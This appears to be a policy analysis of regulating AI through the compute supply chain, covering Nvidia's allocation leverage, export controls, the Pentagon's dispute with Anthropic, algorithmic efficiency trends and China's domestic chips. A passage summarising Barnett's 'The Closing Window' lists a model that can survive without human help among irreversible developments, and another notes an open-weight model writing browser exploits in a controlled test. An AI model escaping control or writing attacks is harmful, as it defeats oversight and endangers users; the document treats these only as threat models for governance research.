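In a shortage, Nvidia can pressure a customer by delivering an order later, without refusing it. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, an undated newsletter, says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how the company divides its chips among cloud operators. In February 2024 he told investors that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready. That policy is reasonable, but it lets Nvidia decide which data centres are ready.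 Later that year Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang for more GPUs.

The head of Groq, a chip company that competes with Nvidia, said in 2024 that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if they also bought from others. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a customer that fears a delay may do what Nvidia wants even if Nvidia never threatens one.

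The delivery queue could be a regulator's most effective tool during a shortage. If a developer refused a safety audit and Nvidia moved its order back by three months, Nvidia would lose almost nothing, because another customer would take the chips, but the developer might fall behind its competitors. If the shortage ended, the developer could buy elsewhere. The Information mentions growing questions about a possible glut next year, so a law that depended on the queue might soon stop working. The law would also need published criteria, because without them outsiders could not tell a safety delay from a commercial one.

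NVIDIA passed American export controls on to its Chinese customers by selling them less capable chips. After the United States restricted sales of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, NVIDIA offered the A800 and H800, which transferred data between chips more slowly. The United States extended its restrictions to those chips in October 2023, and NVIDIA then developed the H20, which had much less computing power than the H100.

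Huang's return does show how much informal influence the government may have over Nvidia. Trump publicly called for it, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The board said Huang was the right person to lead the company. Trump may have exaggerated his role, but only days earlier the board had rejected Huang's offer to return.

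### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether the government could put pressure on a developer through other companies. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

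The designation relied on two procurement laws, one for military systems and one for federal purchases in general. They let officials exclude a risky supplier from government work but do not give the government a general power to stop private companies from trading with each other. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

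The three cloud operators did not cut Anthropic off. In early March they said they would keep offering its Claude models to customers outside defence work, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. Google's $10 billion investment in Anthropic became public in late April. SpaceX, a major military contractor, also became one of Anthropic's suppliers that year. Lockheed Martin, which depends far more on military orders, said it would follow the government's direction on Anthropic, but it was a potential user of Claude, not a supplier.

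The cloud operators had a lot to lose by obeying Hegseth. By November, Anthropic had promised them at least $276 billion over the following decade. The Pentagon's main shared cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion to the three operators and Oracle combined, though they also do other government work. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. But the weak legal basis for Hegseth's demand may have mattered just as much, because the operators' lawyers could tell them that the designation did not require them to drop Anthropic.

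In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic over the designation, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Any such losses have been small compared with its growth.

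### When suppliers complied

The table compares five demands. "Rivals" means other suppliers that could have taken the business.

| Demand | Legal duty | Cost to the supplier | Were rivals bound? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling listed chips to China | Clear | Billions of dollars | Yes, AMD as well, but not Chinese chipmakers | Nvidia stopped, then designed slower chips that the rules allowed |
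| Notice customers who divert chips | Depends partly on what the seller knew | Lost sales, mainly in Southeast Asia | Yes | Nvidia made checks, but smuggling continued |
| Track exported chips, before November 2026 | None | Little for the technology, but possible distrust from foreign buyers | No | Nvidia offered an optional tool, and its trade association opposed the bill |
| Track exported chips, from November 2026 | None yet, but a law is close | Little, while chips are scarce | Not yet, but the law would bind them | Nvidia announced a requirement for smaller foreign cloud operators |
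| End all business with Anthropic | Doubtful | Potentially hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if they also worked for the military | The cloud operators kept supplying Anthropic |

A clear legal duty seems to have mattered most. Nvidia gave up the H20, at a cost of $4.5 billion, because the law left it little choice. Under American export law, a deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. A company that illegally exported $1 billion of chips could be fined $2 billion, while California's law on model developers caps fines at $1 million per violation.

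The size of the loss had more effect on what companies did outside the courtroom. Nvidia lobbied hard when it expected to earn billions in China, and became much more cooperative once it expected almost nothing. This fits the prediction from bargaining theory that a chipmaker may accept a rule that costs it little but fight one that costs it a lot. Companies plainly care whether their rivals are bound too, but the cases provide less evidence on whether rivals need to be, because none involves a clear American rule that applied to Nvidia but not to AMD. Five cases are also too few to separate the three conditions completely, and Nvidia is the supplier in four of them.

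A domestic safety rule would probably meet more resistance than export controls have. China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the last financial year before the H20 restrictions, while four or five large customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Those customers can also lobby Congress. A duty to report every delivery, or to ship only to developers that hold a valid safety certificate, would resemble the rules Nvidia has obeyed, because Nvidia would not have to judge anyone's conduct. A duty to stop supplying "unsafe" developers would be closer to the rules on suspicious customers, which have worked much less well.

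### Using suppliers for other purposes

Governments can use the same power over suppliers for purposes unrelated to safety. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security eased export controls for the United Arab Emirates, partly in recognition of its support for an American military operation. The fee on H200 chip sales raised money. Chatham House argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations have treated advanced chips as a geopolitical prize to restrict or bargain with.

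The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its own limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which many people would regard as safety measures. If the law had required cloud operators to cut off any developer the government named, Anthropic might have had to give in within weeks, long before a court ruled.

A law that enlists suppliers should therefore state which safety violations justify a cutoff, require the regulator to publish its evidence, and let a court review the order before it takes effect, except in an emergency. These limits would slow enforcement, but they would also give suppliers the clear duty that seems to have mattered most in the cases so far, and make it harder for a government to use a safety law in an unrelated dispute.

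## Whether compute stays scarce enough to regulate through

Even a law that gives clear duties to the right suppliers fails if a developer can build a dangerous model without their chips. Better algorithms may reduce the compute needed until a few ordinary chips are enough, or the developer may get chips from a supply chain that the law does not reach.

### How governments could lose control

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, asks whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they wanted to in the future. Barnett starts from a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track every new chip, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. Rival countries would check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was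 catastrophically dangerous.

The plan concentrates on training because a finished model needs few chips to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a plan impractical and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Five are almost impossible to reverse: steady gains in efficiency, new methods that need far less training compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive without human help. Six would be difficult to reverse, including losing track of chips already sold, the spread of chip production to more places, and techniques for training one model across many small clusters.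 The other four, such as countries' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible.

Chip smuggling becomes a bigger problem as training a dangerous model takes fewer chips. A few thousand smuggled chips are far too few if training takes 100,000, but more than enough if it takes 1,000.

Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated because tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones. While a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, inspectors know where to start counting and have few sites to watch. Barnett would therefore restrict exports of chipmaking machines, at least to countries unlikely to accept inspections later. Small buyers would mostly rent compute from large cloud operators instead of owning chips. These policies would limit how many chips exist outside monitored data centres, but would not raise the number that a dangerous model requires.

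Barnett gives no date for when it will be too late and writes that there are "no reliable indicators" before that point, so governments should act early. This is a good argument for cheap measures such as a chip register, which would waste little money if the danger turned out to be distant. It is weaker for expensive measures, because the same uncertainty would justify them at any time.

### What a threshold of 10^26 operations will mean in three years

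Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. At the best-guess rate, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would take 10^23 in three years.

Older estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the high end. It compares models released from 2023 to 2025 and finds a gain of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, though its overall forecast for the following year is 20-fold.

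The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes, as before, that an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed.

| Yearly gain | Source of the figure | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a 145-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Today's requirement | 10^26 | 20,000 |
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2,500 |
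| 3× | Older estimates | 3.7 × 10^24 | 740 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 | 20 |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 1.25 × 10^22 | 2 or 3 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 8 × 10^20 | 1, for only 23 days |

At 3× a year, a regulator would need to find clusters of several hundred chips, which is difficult but possible, while at 10× it would need to find 20 chips, few enough for a small company to keep in a cupboard. After about nine years at the lower rate, or a little over four at the higher one, a single H100 could do the job in 145 days. Lawmakers could lower the threshold in response, but a threshold of 10^23 would cover far more companies, most of them harmless.

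These estimates differ widely partly because they measure different things. The older figures mostly describe the first phase of training, while MIRI's also includes post-training, which now accounts for much of a model's ability. MIRI also measures how little compute later developers need to match a level of ability another developer has already reached. That is the right quantity for this question, but MIRI's estimate of it depends on a small number of models. Epoch AI found published estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year, and warns that developers can tune models to do well on the benchmarks these studies use.

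Better training data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Developers can save compute this way only after someone has trained the larger model.

There is also evidence that small developers benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. By Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The gain grows with the size of the run, and two changes with this property account for 88% of the estimated progress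 (on a logarithmic scale) between 2017 and 2023. If that pattern continues, much of the measured progress came from building bigger clusters, and someone with 20 chips would not get all of it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result for modern models is extrapolated across five more orders of magnitude.

Restricting compute would probably not stop these gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with only eight H100s. However, the compute needed for innovations that used significant resources doubled each year, so a cap might slow future research more than this history suggests.

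### Why the leaders still need more

Frontier developers have used efficiency gains to train better models rather than buy fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that started at 10^26 operations and kept to that trend would use 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. If efficiency also improved tenfold a year, a latecomer could by then match today's model with 10^23 operations, and the frontier developer would be using 125,000 times as much.

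Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete with them by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling their models. Epoch AI doubts that trying to invent better methods would help, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest companies also attract the best researchers. Leaders can copy the follower's methods too. Distillation helps the follower most and might reduce its disadvantage several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The leaders could also make distillation less effective by keeping their best models to themselves.

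Running models also takes more and more compute. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

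This matters for safety because the worst outcomes may require many copies of a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a future in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. The number of automated researchers depends on how much compute is available to run them and how efficiently they use it. Someone with 20 chips might train a model that could do AI research, but could run only a tiny fraction as many copies as a frontier developer, so a limit on compute would still restrict what that person could do.

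Other harms require only one copy of a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Controls on compute offer almost no protection against this kind of harm.

### China's own chips

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings can use, and sales estimates to work out which chips the buildings contain. They estimate that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre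 in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Even with 7% of the largest data centre's compute, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks if Huawei's chips also ran at 40% of their peak speed. China's shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese developers to lead, but it does not keep them below the American legal threshold.

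Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a 25th as much total compute as Nvidia, and they do not expect it to catch up by 2030. High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint for now, and by 2028 the lower performance of Huawei's chips will start to matter more. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

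Chinese developers have made more progress in adapting their software. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek published the code, so other companies can use it. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They explain that Huawei lacked a leading developer to prove its chips, while DeepSeek could not buy the compute it needed. American export controls probably helped bring the two together.

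DeepSeek's statement is about running a finished model, and "substantial" could mean a tenth of its traffic or most of it. The evidence on training is weaker. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China asks in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* whether this is technically plausible. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can train on domestic chips when they have to, but at a higher cost.

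Chinese developers also have access to a lot of Western compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centres is equivalent to about 1 million H100s this year, and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. The forecast came before the November rule on remote access, which could make the 2027 figure much lower. So for now, much of the compute available to Chinese developers is on chips that the US can regulate. A strict rule would cut off some of it but also give them more reason to switch to Huawei.

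### Being first and catching up

Compute may still determine who reaches a new capability first but no longer limit who can reach it later. The evidence so far supports the first claim quite strongly. Epoch AI finds that American companies, which have far more compute, have developed every model at the frontier since 2023.

The second claim is less certain, but the leaders are already only months ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). These followers are large companies with thousands of chips, so their success does not show that a small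 group could train a comparable model from scratch. But once they publish a model's weights, a small group can use that model instead of training its own.

If compute remains decisive for frontier models, chipmakers lose the most, since the largest developers can switch to their own designs. Foundries and memory makers lose the least, because larger clusters need more of their products, whoever designs the chips.

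If latecomers need very little compute, regulation through any layer of the supply chain weakens more than direct regulation of developers. Regulation through foundries and chipmakers weakens most, because they can withhold only new chips and a latecomer could use old ones. Cloud operators could still check their customers, but a training run on 20 chips would look like any of thousands of ordinary jobs. A regulator of developers would have many more companies to find, but it would keep its legal power over any company in its territory, however few chips the company used.

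### What to measure

It would be most useful to measure how quickly a particular dangerous capability comes to need less compute. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency gains differ by an order of magnitude. In his model, knowing the true rate of these gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

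A government could directly measure how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Each year it could pay a team to match an older model's results on a test of, for example, hacking ability, using as little compute as possible. The team would do this once with help from newer models' outputs and once without. If it needed far more compute without them, frontier developers could slow latecomers by guarding their models more closely. Repeating the comparison at several sizes of training run would also show whether small developers gain less from new methods.

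For China, the best evidence would be a model close to the frontier trained entirely on domestic chips, with records of how many chips were used and for how long. DeepSeek could also disclose what share of its traffic runs on Ascend chips. If training on domestic chips and Ascend's share of traffic both grew quickly while Huawei's total output stayed far below Nvidia's, Chinese developers could follow the frontier without American chips, but probably not overtake it.
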